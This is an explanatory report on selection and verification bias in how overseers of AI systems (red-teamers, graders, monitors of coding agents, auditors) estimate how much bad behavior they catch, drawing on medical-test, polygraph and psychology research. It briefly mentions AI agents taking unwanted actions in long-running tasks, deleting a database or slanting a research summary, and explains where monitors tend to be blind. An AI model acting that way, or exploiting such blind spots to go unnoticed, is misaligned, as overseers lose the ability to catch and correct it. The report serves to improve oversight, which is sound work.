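# Selection bias in overseers' confidence that they can spot bad AI behavior

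## What overseers claim when they say they can spot bad behavior

The toupee fallacy is the mistake of judging one's skill at spotting something from the cases one has spotted. Its name comes from the remark "All toupees look fake; I've never seen one that I couldn't tell was fake." Natalie Reed's *Passability And The Toupée Fallacy* (2012) discusses a near-identical version in writing about people who believe they can always recognize a transgender woman. Reed pointed out that a convincing toupee passes for real hair, so the observer never counts it as a toupee. Suppose the speaker has met a hundred people in toupees. Whether the speaker noticed two, ten, or ninety of the toupees, all the noticed ones would have looked fake. The speaker's memories would support the remark at any level of skill, so the remark isn't evidence of skill.

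According to the skeptics' reference page *Logical Fallacies*, someone makes this error by claiming always to recognize something, unaware of the times they missed it. The page gives the example "I always know when someone is lying to me" and reports that people generally credit Rebecca Watson with the name. In March 2026, a commenter on *Don't let LLMs write for you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave another example. Many listeners were certain they could hear the difference between compressed mp3 files and uncompressed ones, but they could do so only when the mp3s were badly made. When they heard a good mp3, they assumed it was the uncompressed file, so the failure never counted against their belief.

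One experiment shows how many cases can go unnoticed. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, participants dealt face to face with a traveller who was wearing a lifelike mask. Only 13% mentioned the mask unprompted. When the experimenters prompted the others, a further 11% of them said that he had disguised his appearance. The total was about 23%, so more than three quarters of the participants had taken the mask for an ordinary face. Once the experimenters said that he might be wearing a mask, 90% thought he was, but this is weaker evidence because the warning suggested the answer. Without that warning, most participants would not have remembered seeing a mask, and the few who noticed it could have said honestly that every mask they remembered seeing had looked like a mask.

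### Who oversees AI systems, and which judgments anyone checks

In this report, an overseer is any person or program that judges whether an AI system behaved badly.

Red-teamers attack a model to see whether they can make it misbehave. A successful attack leaves a transcript that colleagues can read and rerun, but when an attack fails, nobody knows whether the model was sound or the attack was weak.

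Graders score a model's outputs against some standard, often in bulk, and many graders are themselves language models. OpenAI has AI judges read conversations in which the user's mood worsened and look for a fault that might explain the change. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, and some of the faults seemed imperceptible to users. But because this method selects conversations in which the user became unhappy, faults that left the user content are less likely to be reviewed.

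Monitors watch an AI system while it works and raise alerts. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding agents, and IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that the monitor had covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and none outside such tests reached the highest level. Staff reviewed the moderate alerts. Employees' own reports of bad behavior provided one check on the remaining conversations. OpenAI says the monitor had flagged every interaction they reported, which is encouraging but only covers behavior that employees notice.

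Auditors examine a model, or a developer's evidence about a model, and give an opinion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes one version of this work as holding a developer accountable, from outside, for having adequate evidence for its claims about risk. Its example is a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of the AI company Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. A favorable opinion is typically tested only if something goes wrong later.

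In all of these jobs, overseers usually look more closely at cases they flag but don't recheck the ones they pass. Statisticians call the resulting error in estimated detection rates "verification bias", and psychologists call learning under these conditions learning from "selective feedback".

### The two-by-two table

Sorting every case by whether the behavior was actually bad and whether the overseer flagged it helps show what an overseer can and cannot know. The numbers below are invented, for an overseer who reads 10,000 transcripts.

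| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (catches) | 10 (false alarms) | 50 |
| Passed | 60 (misses) | 9,890 (correct passes) | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate, which other fields call sensitivity or recall, is the share of bad cases that the overseer flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The remaining 60% is the false negative rate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper on software that detects AI-written text, Jabarian and Imas (2025) name this rate as one of two key statistics that a detector should minimize. A false alarm is an acceptable case that the overseer flags. There are 10 among the 9,900 acceptable cases, about 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 40 of 50, or 80%.

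When bad cases are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well an overseer spots them. This overseer is right 99.3% of the time, but someone who passed every transcript without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

Precision also depends on how common bad behavior is, which is separate from the overseer's skill. If an overseer has a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, precision drops from 80% to about 4% when the base rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The overseer is just as skilled as before, but there are far fewer bad cases to catch and about as many acceptable ones to flag by mistake.

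Many overseers give each case a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms, so the detection rate partly reflects the choice of threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that choice. It is the probability that a random bad case receives a higher suspicion score than a random acceptable one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Computing it requires knowing which cases were bad, including those the overseer did not find suspicious.

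Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. To measure it, someone must ask the overseer how sure they are, which the table doesn't show, and the result depends on what the question is about. If the overseer above claims to be 80% sure of each flag, that confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 50 flags are right. The same overseer might guess that they catch 90% of bad behavior when they actually catch 40%. Following up their flags wouldn't correct that guess, and a long run of confirmed flags could easily make them more confident in it.

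### Three claims inside "I can spot it"

An overseer who says "I can spot bad behavior" may mean that a particular flag is correct, that they catch most of it, or that a model with no flags on its record doesn't behave badly. Testing each claim requires data from different cells of the table.

"This flag is right" is a claim about precision, so testing it requires knowing only about the flagged cases, both catches and false alarms, and not about the misses. This is the claim overseers can best support, provided that somebody investigates the flags, but often nobody does. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a deaf woman named Campbell, a practised writer, who had to defend herself on Reddit roughly a dozen times in five months against commenters who accused her of using AI or being one, usually without giving a reason. An accuser who moves on to the next thread may well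 remember her as a catch. The LessWrong commenter made the same point about AI prose in general. Readers count human writing with the supposed tics as AI writing and AI writing without them as human, so neither mistake leads them to doubt their theory.

"I catch most of it" is a claim about the detection rate, so checking it requires counting all the bad cases, both caught and missed. High precision doesn't establish it. Epoch AI, a research group, tested several AI-text detectors on 495 human-written passages of roughly 500 words, along with passages by AI. Only one detector, Originality.ai, mistook any of the human passages for AI. The detectors caught nearly all the AI text produced from a basic prompt, but missed a substantial share when the AI was imitating a particular style, especially in scientific writing. A flag from one of the better detectors is therefore strong evidence that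 AI wrote the text, while a pass is weak evidence that a person did, at least where the writer had reason to disguise it. What "most of it" means also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, and an overseer who has seen only easy ones will have the wrong mix in mind.

The claim that "a clean record means a clean model" depends on what share of the cases an overseer passes are actually bad, which depends on both the detection rate and the base rate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having some bad habit, and a model with the habit will show it five times in the transcripts under review. The overseer catches each instance with probability 40% and raises no false alarms. If the five chances of detection are independent, the overseer misses all five instances with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A clean record then lowers the probability of the habit from 20% to about 2%, even though the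 overseer misses most individual instances.

That result depends mostly on the assumption that the overseer catches or misses each instance independently. If the five instances look so alike that an overseer who misses one misses them all, a bad model has a 60% chance of a clean record, and the probability of the habit only falls to about 13%. An overseer who wrongly believes that their detection rate is 90% will, on the same all-or-nothing assumption, put that probability at about 2.4%. Overseers who overestimate how much they catch will therefore be too confident that the model doesn't have the habit.

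Detection rates also leave out behavior that never came up, because it isn't in the record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. An evaluation can miss failures like these because its grader passes bad behavior or because the test never gives the model occasion to behave badly, and a better grader would fix only the first problem.

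### Low skill, excess confidence, and where the excess comes from

The toupee fallacy weakens overseers' evidence that they can spot bad behavior, but they may still be good at it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested people who often use language models for writing on articles whose origin the researchers knew. The majority vote of five participants misjudged only 1 of 300 articles, better than most of the commercial and open-source detectors in the comparison, even when the AI text had been paraphrased or "humanized." The participants had no special training or feedback. A vote of five is usually more accurate than its individual members, so the result somewhat overstates any one reader's accuracy. Still, if one of them had said "I can tell" before the test, the claim would have been more or less true, even though the evidence for it was poor.

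That study's headline figure measures skill. Overconfidence is a separate quantity, the gap between how well people think they performed and how well they did, so measuring it takes both numbers. A highly skilled overseer can still be overconfident (95% right but 99.9% sure), and a poor one may be well aware of their limits. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports both numbers. Its participants tried to tell real product reviews from AI-made fakes and did little better than chance. Their average confidence was well above their accuracy, and confidence had no significant correlation with performance, so it didn't help identify the good judges.

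Selection is only one possible cause of any overconfidence. But even an overseer who wants the truth, remembers every case and counts honestly will overestimate their detection rate if they never learn of their misses and treat the cases they know about as a fair sample.

Confirmation bias, by contrast, works on evidence that the person had. *Logical Fallacies* gives the example of someone who thinks they are psychic because they dream of people and then run into them the next day, but who forgets the many dreams that weren't followed by a meeting. The dreamer could have written those dreams down, whereas people can't record the toupees they mistook for hair because they never noticed them. People easily confuse the two biases. The LessWrong commenter with the mp3 example called the problem "confirmation bias," though most of what the comment describes is selection.

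Motive can also bias judgment. *Logical Fallacies* gives the example of a drug company that reasons its new medication must be the best on the market, since otherwise competitors will outsell it. A developer with a launch date has a similar reason to interpret its own safety tests generously. Motive can make people more suspicious, too. Another commenter under *Don't let LLMs write for you* suggested that some of the case against AI writing comes from hatred and fear of AI.

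The causes call for different remedies. Telling overseers which of a sample of the cases they passed were actually bad should cure confidence that rests on selection. It should help less with overseers who look for confirmation, unless someone keeps a tally, and motivated overseers can always find a reason to discount those misses. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy can't show which of these three causes is responsible. The fake-review experiment rules out one version of the selection explanation, because participants got no feedback during the task and so couldn't have become overconfident from a biased sample of results there. Their overconfidence may have come from years of noticing only the clumsy fakes, or from something else. Their confidence also fell steadily during the task while their accuracy rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which unchecked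 judgments can only make people more confident.

Automated overseers aren't vain, but selection bias still affects estimates of how much they catch. When engineers estimate a monitor's detection rate from its own log of confirmed alerts, they leave out the bad behavior it missed. If they also tune the monitor on that log, it may get better at catching the kinds of behavior it already caught, and the log will look more impressive each month whether or not the monitor is missing less.

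## Why a record of catches does not show the misses

Medical researchers worked out the statistics of this problem long before anyone monitored a language model. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a man's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, treat this as a typical source of verification bias. A clinic's files therefore hold many biopsy results for men with high PSA and very few for men with low PSA. If the clinic calculates the test's detection rate from those files, it will find that the test caught nearly every cancer the clinic knows about.

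One large trial recommended a biopsy to men regardless of their PSA. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (2005), analyzed 5,587 men who had at least one biopsy during the trial, 1,225 of whom turned out to have cancer. A PSA cutoff of 4.1 ng/ml caught only 20.5% of those cancers. This isn't the detection rate for men in general, because the trial admitted only men who started with a PSA of 3.0 ng/ml or lower. PSA was also better at detecting the most aggressive cancers. Still, a detection rate this low would hardly have shown in an ordinary clinic's files.

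Begg and Greenes published the first correction for verification bias in 1983. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the investigators hadn't recognized. A later review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. These investigators had set out to measure accuracy, so people who oversee AI systems seem unlikely to avoid the mistake by instinct.

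### How the apparent detection rate climbs to 100%

Suppose an overseer flags a share *s* of all bad cases, so that *s* is the true detection rate. Investigators then check some of the flagged cases and some of the passed ones. Let *r* be how often they check a passed case relative to a flagged one: *r* = 1 means equally often, and *r* = 0.1 means a tenth as often. Misses then enter the record at *r* times the rate of catches, and the detection rate among the checked cases is

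apparent detection rate = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

When *r* = 1, the denominator is 1 and the apparent rate equals the true one. As *r* shrinks toward 0, so does the term for misses, and the apparent rate approaches *s*/*s*, which is 100% for any overseer who catches anything.

| True detection rate | Apparent rate, *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
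| 40% | 40% | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |

When investigators check flagged and passed cases equally often, the best and worst overseers in the table are 80 points apart. The gap shrinks to 8 points when investigators check passed cases a hundredth as often as flagged ones, and disappears when they check only flagged cases.

Verification bias also makes overseers look worse at leaving acceptable cases alone, because the checked cases include most of the false alarms and few of the correct passes. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated algorithms that search medical records for patients with a disease. Analyzing only the checked patients overstated the detection rate by 13 percentage points on average and understated by 38 points the share of healthy patients the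 algorithm passed. Someone who sees only the checked cases may therefore think an overseer catches almost everything but raises many false alarms, when the overseer is closer to one who misses many bad cases and raises few false alarms.

De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that precision stays unbiased as long as the decision to check a case depends only on whether the test flagged it. If investigators also pick which flags to check by how serious they look, the measured precision will be biased too.

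### Weighting the misses back in

Begg and Greenes' correction estimates the catches by multiplying the total number of flagged cases by the share of checked flags that proved bad. It estimates the misses by multiplying the total number of passed cases by the share of checked passes that proved bad. The corrected detection rate is the estimated catches divided by the sum of the two estimates.

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through real data on a heart scan. Of 2,688 patients who had the scan, only 471 went on to angiography, an invasive test that settles whether an artery has narrowed. Angiography found disease in 195 of the 427 patients checked after a positive scan and in 5 of the 44 checked after a negative one. The scan had therefore detected 195 of the 200 confirmed cases, or 97.5%. But 1,423 patients had positive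 scans and 1,265 had negative ones. Scaling the results up to those totals gives about 650 catches and 144 misses, so the corrected detection rate is 82%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to check did not depend on who was ill. As de Groot and colleagues point out, nobody can test this assumption with the available data, because that would require knowing which unchecked patients were ill. Arifin and Yusof also tried a method that lets the decision to check depend on the disease itself, and their estimate fell to 71%. Overseers of AI systems face the same problem. If staff reopen passed transcripts because something in them seemed odd, those transcripts probably contain more misses than the rest, and scaling up from them will overstate the total. If staff only reopen transcripts that are quick to judge, they may well understate it.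 Choosing passed transcripts at random removes this problem.

Even with random choice, the whole estimate can depend on a handful of misses. Cronin and Vickers give the example of a cancer screening program in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal image. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal images and find 5. The detection rate is 91% among biopsied patients and 57% after correcting for those not biopsied. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%.

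Cronin and Vickers describe a published example of the last of these, a study of a swab test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 participants received the definitive examination. The study found no misses and reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. A single miss would have lowered that rate to 70%.

### Ten thousand transcripts

A hypothetical monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. Like the monitor in the earlier example, it catches 40 of the bad transcripts, but it also flags 99 acceptable ones, or 1% of the acceptable ones.

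| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 99 | 139 |
| Passed | 60 | 9,801 | 9,861 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Staff investigate all 139 flags and confirm that 40 are bad. Employees also report 12 blatant cases of bad behavior, all of which the monitor had flagged. Nobody opens the other 9,861 transcripts. The team knows of 40 bad transcripts, and the monitor caught them all, so its detection rate appears to be 100%. The true detection rate is 40%, and precision is 40 out of 139, or 29%.

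The monitor flagged all 12 transcripts that employees reported, but the reports are not an independent test, because employees report what they notice, and the blatant cases they notice tend to be the ones that a monitor finds easiest. The reports are good evidence that the monitor catches blatant misbehavior, but almost no evidence about the 60 misses. If the 12 were a random draw from the 100 bad transcripts, they would be overwhelming evidence of skill, because a monitor that catches 40% would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of flagging all of them. The employee reports at OpenAI are evidence of the same kind as the reports here. Capture-recapture, which estimates the number of unseen cases from how much the detectors overlap, is also less reliable when two detectors tend to notice the same cases.

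Suppose that staff read 500 of the passed transcripts, chosen at random. On average they will find 3 of the 60 misses. Each miss they find stands for about 20, so finding 3 implies about 60 misses and a detection rate of 40%, which is correct. But they could easily find 1, for an estimate of 67%, or 5, for an estimate of 29%. About 4% of the time they will find none, and the corrected estimate will still be 100%.

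When a sample contains no misses, Tang and colleagues give a range. They find the largest number of misses that would leave at least a 2.5% chance of finding none in the sample. In this example the number is 70, so even a sample of 500 with no misses is compatible with a detection rate as low as 36%. They also tested random sampling on breast cancer records whose outcomes they already knew. The algorithm's true detection rate for recurrences within three years was 63%, and 95% of the estimates from samples of 125 patients the algorithm had passed fell between 45% and 87%. Random sampling removes nearly all of the bias, but a small sample still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

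### What "we know of no misses" is worth

Teams that haven't sampled the cases their overseer passed often have only a clean record as evidence, meaning that no miss has come to light. Under Bayes' rule, the value of that evidence depends on how likely a clean record is with a good overseer compared with a poor one. If it is equally likely with either, the record shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the overseer.

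Suppose again that there are 100 bad transcripts. A good overseer would miss 5 of them and a poor one would miss 60. Before seeing the record, an observer thinks the overseer is equally likely to be good or poor. The table shows what the observer concludes for several probabilities that any one miss is discovered.

| Chance that each miss comes to light | Clean record if the overseer is poor | Clean record if the overseer is good | Probability that an overseer with a clean record is good |
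|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 99.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 55% | 95% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 77% | 94% |

If misses never come to light, good and poor overseers will all have clean records, so a clean record doesn't help tell them apart. But suppose each miss has a 5% chance of coming to light. A poor overseer with 60 misses would then have a clean record only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so a clean record would be strong evidence of skill. A team that says "we would have heard by now" is therefore making a good argument if at least one of its misses would probably have come to light.

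A clean record is weaker evidence of skill where bad behavior is rare, because there are fewer misses to discover. If only 10 of the transcripts had been bad, the poor overseer would have missed 6 and had a 74% chance of a clean record, even if each miss had a 5% chance of being discovered.

The calculation also assumes that each miss comes to light independently of the others. Suppose instead that anyone would learn of the misses only if an outside investigator obtained the full logs, and that this has a 5% chance of happening. Each miss still has a 5% chance of coming to light, but they all come out together or not at all. The good and the poor overseer then each have a 95% chance of a clean record, so a clean record is no evidence of which overseer is better.

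This chance probably varies a lot with the kind of behavior. People notice when an agent deletes a customer's database, but they may never notice that a research summary left out an inconvenient result. So a team's clean record can be good evidence that its monitor catches destructive actions without being evidence that it catches slanted summaries. Einhorn and Hogarth modeled a similar problem for employers, who rarely find out when an applicant they rejected would have done well.

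### Trusting a single flag too much

Overseers can also trust individual flags too much, which is a different mistake from overrating the detection rate. It usually comes from base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case on its own details and give too little weight to how common such cases are.

Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated the tendency in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group the reverse. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to the man's profession, the median estimate in both groups was 50%. Participants used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, so they did understand them.

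Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) gave 60 students and doctors at Harvard teaching hospitals a problem that is closer to monitoring. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. The participants were asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result has the disease. If the test catches every real case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%. The wording accounts for some of the difficulty. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) restated similar problems as counts of people, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 46%.

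Someone could make the same error about the monitor in the example. If they hear that it flags only 1% of acceptable transcripts, they might conclude that a flag has a 99% chance of being right, but only 29% of flags are right.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee writing for the US government showed that a test can make fewer false accusations while missing more spies. Its example has 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a lie-detector test more accurate than the evidence supports. On a sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, including 8 of the spies, so about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. On a strict setting, 41 people fail, including 2 of the spies, or about 1 in 20. An agency that switched to the strict setting would find that a person who failed was about ten times as likely to be a spy, but it would catch only 2 spies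 instead of 8. The committee warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures.

The remedies also differ. Staff who investigate all 139 flags will learn the monitor's precision, whatever they had assumed about base rates, but this can't correct an overestimate of its detection rate.

### When the overseer also confirms the catch

Investigating flags reveals their precision only if the investigators can find out the truth without relying on the flag. *Incorporation bias* arises when the result being tested helps decide what counts as the right answer. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* finds this bias in three studies of how police officers judge whether someone is impaired by drugs. In all three, the field sobriety test was part of both the officers' method and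 the standard for whether the person was impaired, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

Something similar can happen when a reviewer reads a monitor's explanation of a flag before reading the transcript. Suppose reviewers are persuaded by the explanations and confirm half of the 99 false alarms along with the 40 real catches. The team would then record about 90 confirmed catches out of 139 flags and put precision at 64% instead of 29%. Circular confirmation can therefore distort precision, the one figure that verification bias does not affect.

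It can also spoil the correction. Tang and colleagues assume that chart reviewers are always right. If the reviewer of the 500 passed transcripts is another copy of the model that runs the monitor, it may overlook the same things. A reviewer who recognizes only one in three misses would typically find one where there are three, and the team would estimate a detection rate of 67%.

Teams may also hold flagged and passed cases to different standards of proof. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a quick test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and those who tested negative a follow-up phone call. However, 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the figures, the estimated chance that a negative result meant no fracture fell below the target of 97%. A monitoring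 team also uses a weaker check for passed cases if it reads flagged transcripts in full but counts a passed one as fine when nobody complains.

Lie detection has a long history of circular confirmation. To measure the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, researchers have often relied on confessions to establish which suspects were guilty. But a failed test can help produce a confession, since the police press harder and the suspect may think further denial is useless. The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass, for a true detection rate of 67%. If 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass confess, 60 of the confessions will come from suspects who failed and 10 from suspects who passed. A study of confirmed cases would then report that the polygraph caught 60 of 70 guilty suspects, or 86%. The formula for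 the apparent detection rate gives the same result with *r* = 1/3, because confessions confirm misses at a third of the rate at which they confirm catches.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Does confession criterion case selection inflate polygraph accuracy* (2002) used cases from a large US government program to compare guilty suspects who confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators caught by other means. It found no difference in how well the polygraph detected the two groups, and concluded that critics overstate the problem when they treat every study based on confessions as contaminated. This is evidence against a large bias from confessions in particular, but it doesn't settle the matter, because neither group includes guilty suspects who passed the test and were never caught.

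According to the National Research Council, polygraph practitioners have always claimed extremely high accuracy, and research has rarely supported them. An examiner who hears confessions after failed tests but little after passed ones gets feedback that would produce such confidence. But the council also found that many of the agencies and researchers involved had a stake in the polygraph's success, so the polygraph's history can't show how much of that confidence came from selective feedback.

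## Experiments on people who see only some of their results

In 1978 the decision researchers Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published a model of how people learn to trust their own poor judgment. Earlier research had found that experts and laypeople often judge badly yet are very confident, and Einhorn and Hogarth wanted to know why experience doesn't correct them. They argued that the results people see can be good for reasons unrelated to their judgment.

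### The employer who sees only the people hired

Suppose that 100 people apply for 20 jobs and that 80 of the applicants would do well if hired. An employer who picks at random will, on average, hire 16 people who do well and 4 who don't. The employer could easily mistake this 80% success rate for skill at choosing applicants. A perfect judge would have hired 20 people who do well, only four more. Neither employer learns how the 80 rejected applicants would have done.

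Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarize the model and name several features of the task that can produce good results regardless of how good the judgment is. One is the base rate, the share of applicants who would succeed. If only 20 of the 100 would succeed, 20 hires drawn from the hat would include about 4 successes, and the employer would soon suspect a problem.

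The success rate among hires also depends on the selection ratio, the share of applicants hired. Suppose half the applicants would do well, and the employer's ratings correlate at only 0.3 with later performance. If ratings and performance follow bell curves, about 60% of hires succeed when the employer hires the top-rated half, and about 71% succeed when it hires the top-rated tenth. The employer judges people equally well in both cases, but looks better at it when there are more applicants per job.

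Being selected can also help people succeed. New employees get training, colleagues to learn from and a reason to try. If half of the people who would otherwise have failed succeed because of this, the employer with the hat will see a 90% success rate.

Using a model, Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and stay overconfident in poor judgment. They also noted that people tend to remember how often something happened rather than how often it could have happened, and rarely look for evidence against their beliefs. A model can only show that confidence could grow this way, so testing whether it does requires experiments in which people make many decisions and see only some of the results.

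### Filling in the unseen outcomes

*Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes an experiment from *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007). Sixty-four people had to pick out profitable companies using four facts about each one, such as the number of staff. Half of the companies were profitable. One group of 32 made 120 decisions and learned the outcome every time. The other 32 made 240 decisions but learned the outcome only for companies they selected, so anyone who selected about half would see about as many outcomes as the first group. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

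In this final test, people trained with full feedback selected 52% of the companies, and people trained with selective feedback selected 33%. Elwin and colleagues propose that people fill in the outcome of a rejected case with what they expected, then learn from it as if they had seen it. Someone who rejects a company because it will probably lose money remembers it as a company that lost money. After many such decisions, profitable companies seem rarer than they are. A model that treated every rejection as correct predicted a selection rate of 34%, very close to the 33% observed with selective feedback.

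Even so, Elwin and colleagues reported that selective feedback did not impair performance, but overall accuracy can hide missed cases. When half the companies are profitable, someone who selects a third of all the companies can find at most two thirds of the profitable ones, even if every selection is right. Their overall accuracy may barely change, because they also make fewer bad selections. An overseer trained this way could keep a respectable accuracy while their detection rate fell.

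Ghaffarzadegan simulated how the selection rate might fall. The simulated learner scores each case and selects those above a threshold. A bad selection raises the threshold, and a missed good case lowers it. With full feedback, the two adjustments balance near the best threshold. If the learner sees no outcomes for rejected cases and assumes they were all rightly rejected, only the upward adjustments remain, so the threshold rises and the learner selects fewer and fewer cases. Assuming every rejection was a mistake also causes a large bias, but in the other direction. The right assumption is somewhere in between, and the learner can't tell where from the feedback.

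The simulation matched the participants' selection rate when the simulated learner was too confident that its rejections were correct. However, many combinations of skill, confidence and learning speed fit equally well, so the match can't show how confident the real participants were.

Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) varied the base rate of positive cases in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*. People with full feedback performed best, but their advantage was small after 300 practice decisions. When 50% or 80% of cases were positive, people who got feedback only on their positive decisions made fewer of them than people with full feedback. When 20% were positive, both groups ended up making positive decisions at about the same rate, though those with selective feedback took longer to reach it. Stewart and colleagues count these results as partial support for the idea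 that people fill in unseen outcomes. Bad behavior by AI systems is usually much rarer than 20%, so the result at 20% may matter more for oversight than the results at 50% and 80%.

Two experiments in *Living and Learning* (2012) used a recruitment task and examined beliefs directly. Participants who hired fewer applicants came to believe that fewer were suitable, as if they had counted the rejected ones as unsuitable. Participants also kept their initial false beliefs despite practice, because they hired the applicants those beliefs favored and then saw results that fit. When the task was to learn rather than to perform well, participants hired more applicants, saw a more representative sample and corrected their false beliefs.

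### Whether selective feedback raises confidence

So selective feedback did not reduce accuracy much in these experiments, although it often made people select less. There is less direct evidence about confidence.

Fischer and Budescu (2005), in *When do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*, tracked confidence and performance as people learned a new skill. Ninety participants made 1,200 decisions in three modes (screening, discrimination and classification) and at three base rates. Screening, the mode most like hiring or monitoring, tended to make people overconfident. In the discrimination mode, people learned quickly and their confidence matched their performance well. In the classification mode, which gave the most detailed feedback, the match improved slowly but steadily. The study is the best support here for the claim that people can practise a task at length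 and still be overconfident. But the modes also differed in how they presented the information, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

*Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* gives a direct comparison, though with only 18 people. They chose repeatedly between options and said how likely they were to be right. When they were trying to win and saw only the outcome of the option they chose, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 percentage points. When they also saw the outcome of the option they hadn't chosen, the excess was 2.5 points. When they were trying to avoid losses, it was only 1.6 points even if they saw just the chosen option's outcome. Hidden outcomes seem to inflate confidence most when the outcomes people do see are pleasant.

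People also correct poorly for selection even when they have everything they need. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015), participants spent 100 rounds recommending either a safe project with a known payoff or a risky one that might be good or bad. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided which project went ahead. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only if the majority had chosen it. In one version, the computers tended to recommend the risky project when it was good, so the risky projects that went ahead were better than average.

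Participants could have corrected for this by looking only at the rounds in which their own vote had been decisive, but essentially nobody did so fully. Most chose the risky project too often, and even when Esponda and Vespa offered money for an accurate estimate of how often it was good, participants mostly ignored the selection. The typical participant did give decisive rounds about three times as much weight as other rounds, but this didn't help much because only a third of rounds were decisive. A person who reviews only the transcripts that an automated filter sends them faces a similar problem if they use those transcripts to judge AI behavior in general.

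Enke (2020) found that many people estimate a population's average by averaging the numbers they see, even when those numbers are a selected sample. Many participants apparently didn't even think of the missing numbers. This differs from assuming that the unseen outcomes were as expected, though an overseer who did either could end up counting no misses. A reminder that passed cases exist might help an overseer who has forgotten them, but not one who remembers them as correct.

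### Overconfidence without any selection

People can also be overconfident when nobody has filtered their feedback, or when they have had none. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) ran eight experiments on tasks such as predicting stock prices and horse races. In the stock experiment, one group studied four price charts without learning what the stocks did next, then predicted whether other stocks had risen or fallen. They were right 44% of the time and on average 67% sure. Another group, which did learn what the four stocks had done, was right 49% of the time and 64% sure. Across the experiments, studying solved examples generally neither raised nor lowered overconfidence. Telling people a task was almost impossible lowered it only modestly. Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that people quickly form theories about how to do a task and then assume the theories are right.

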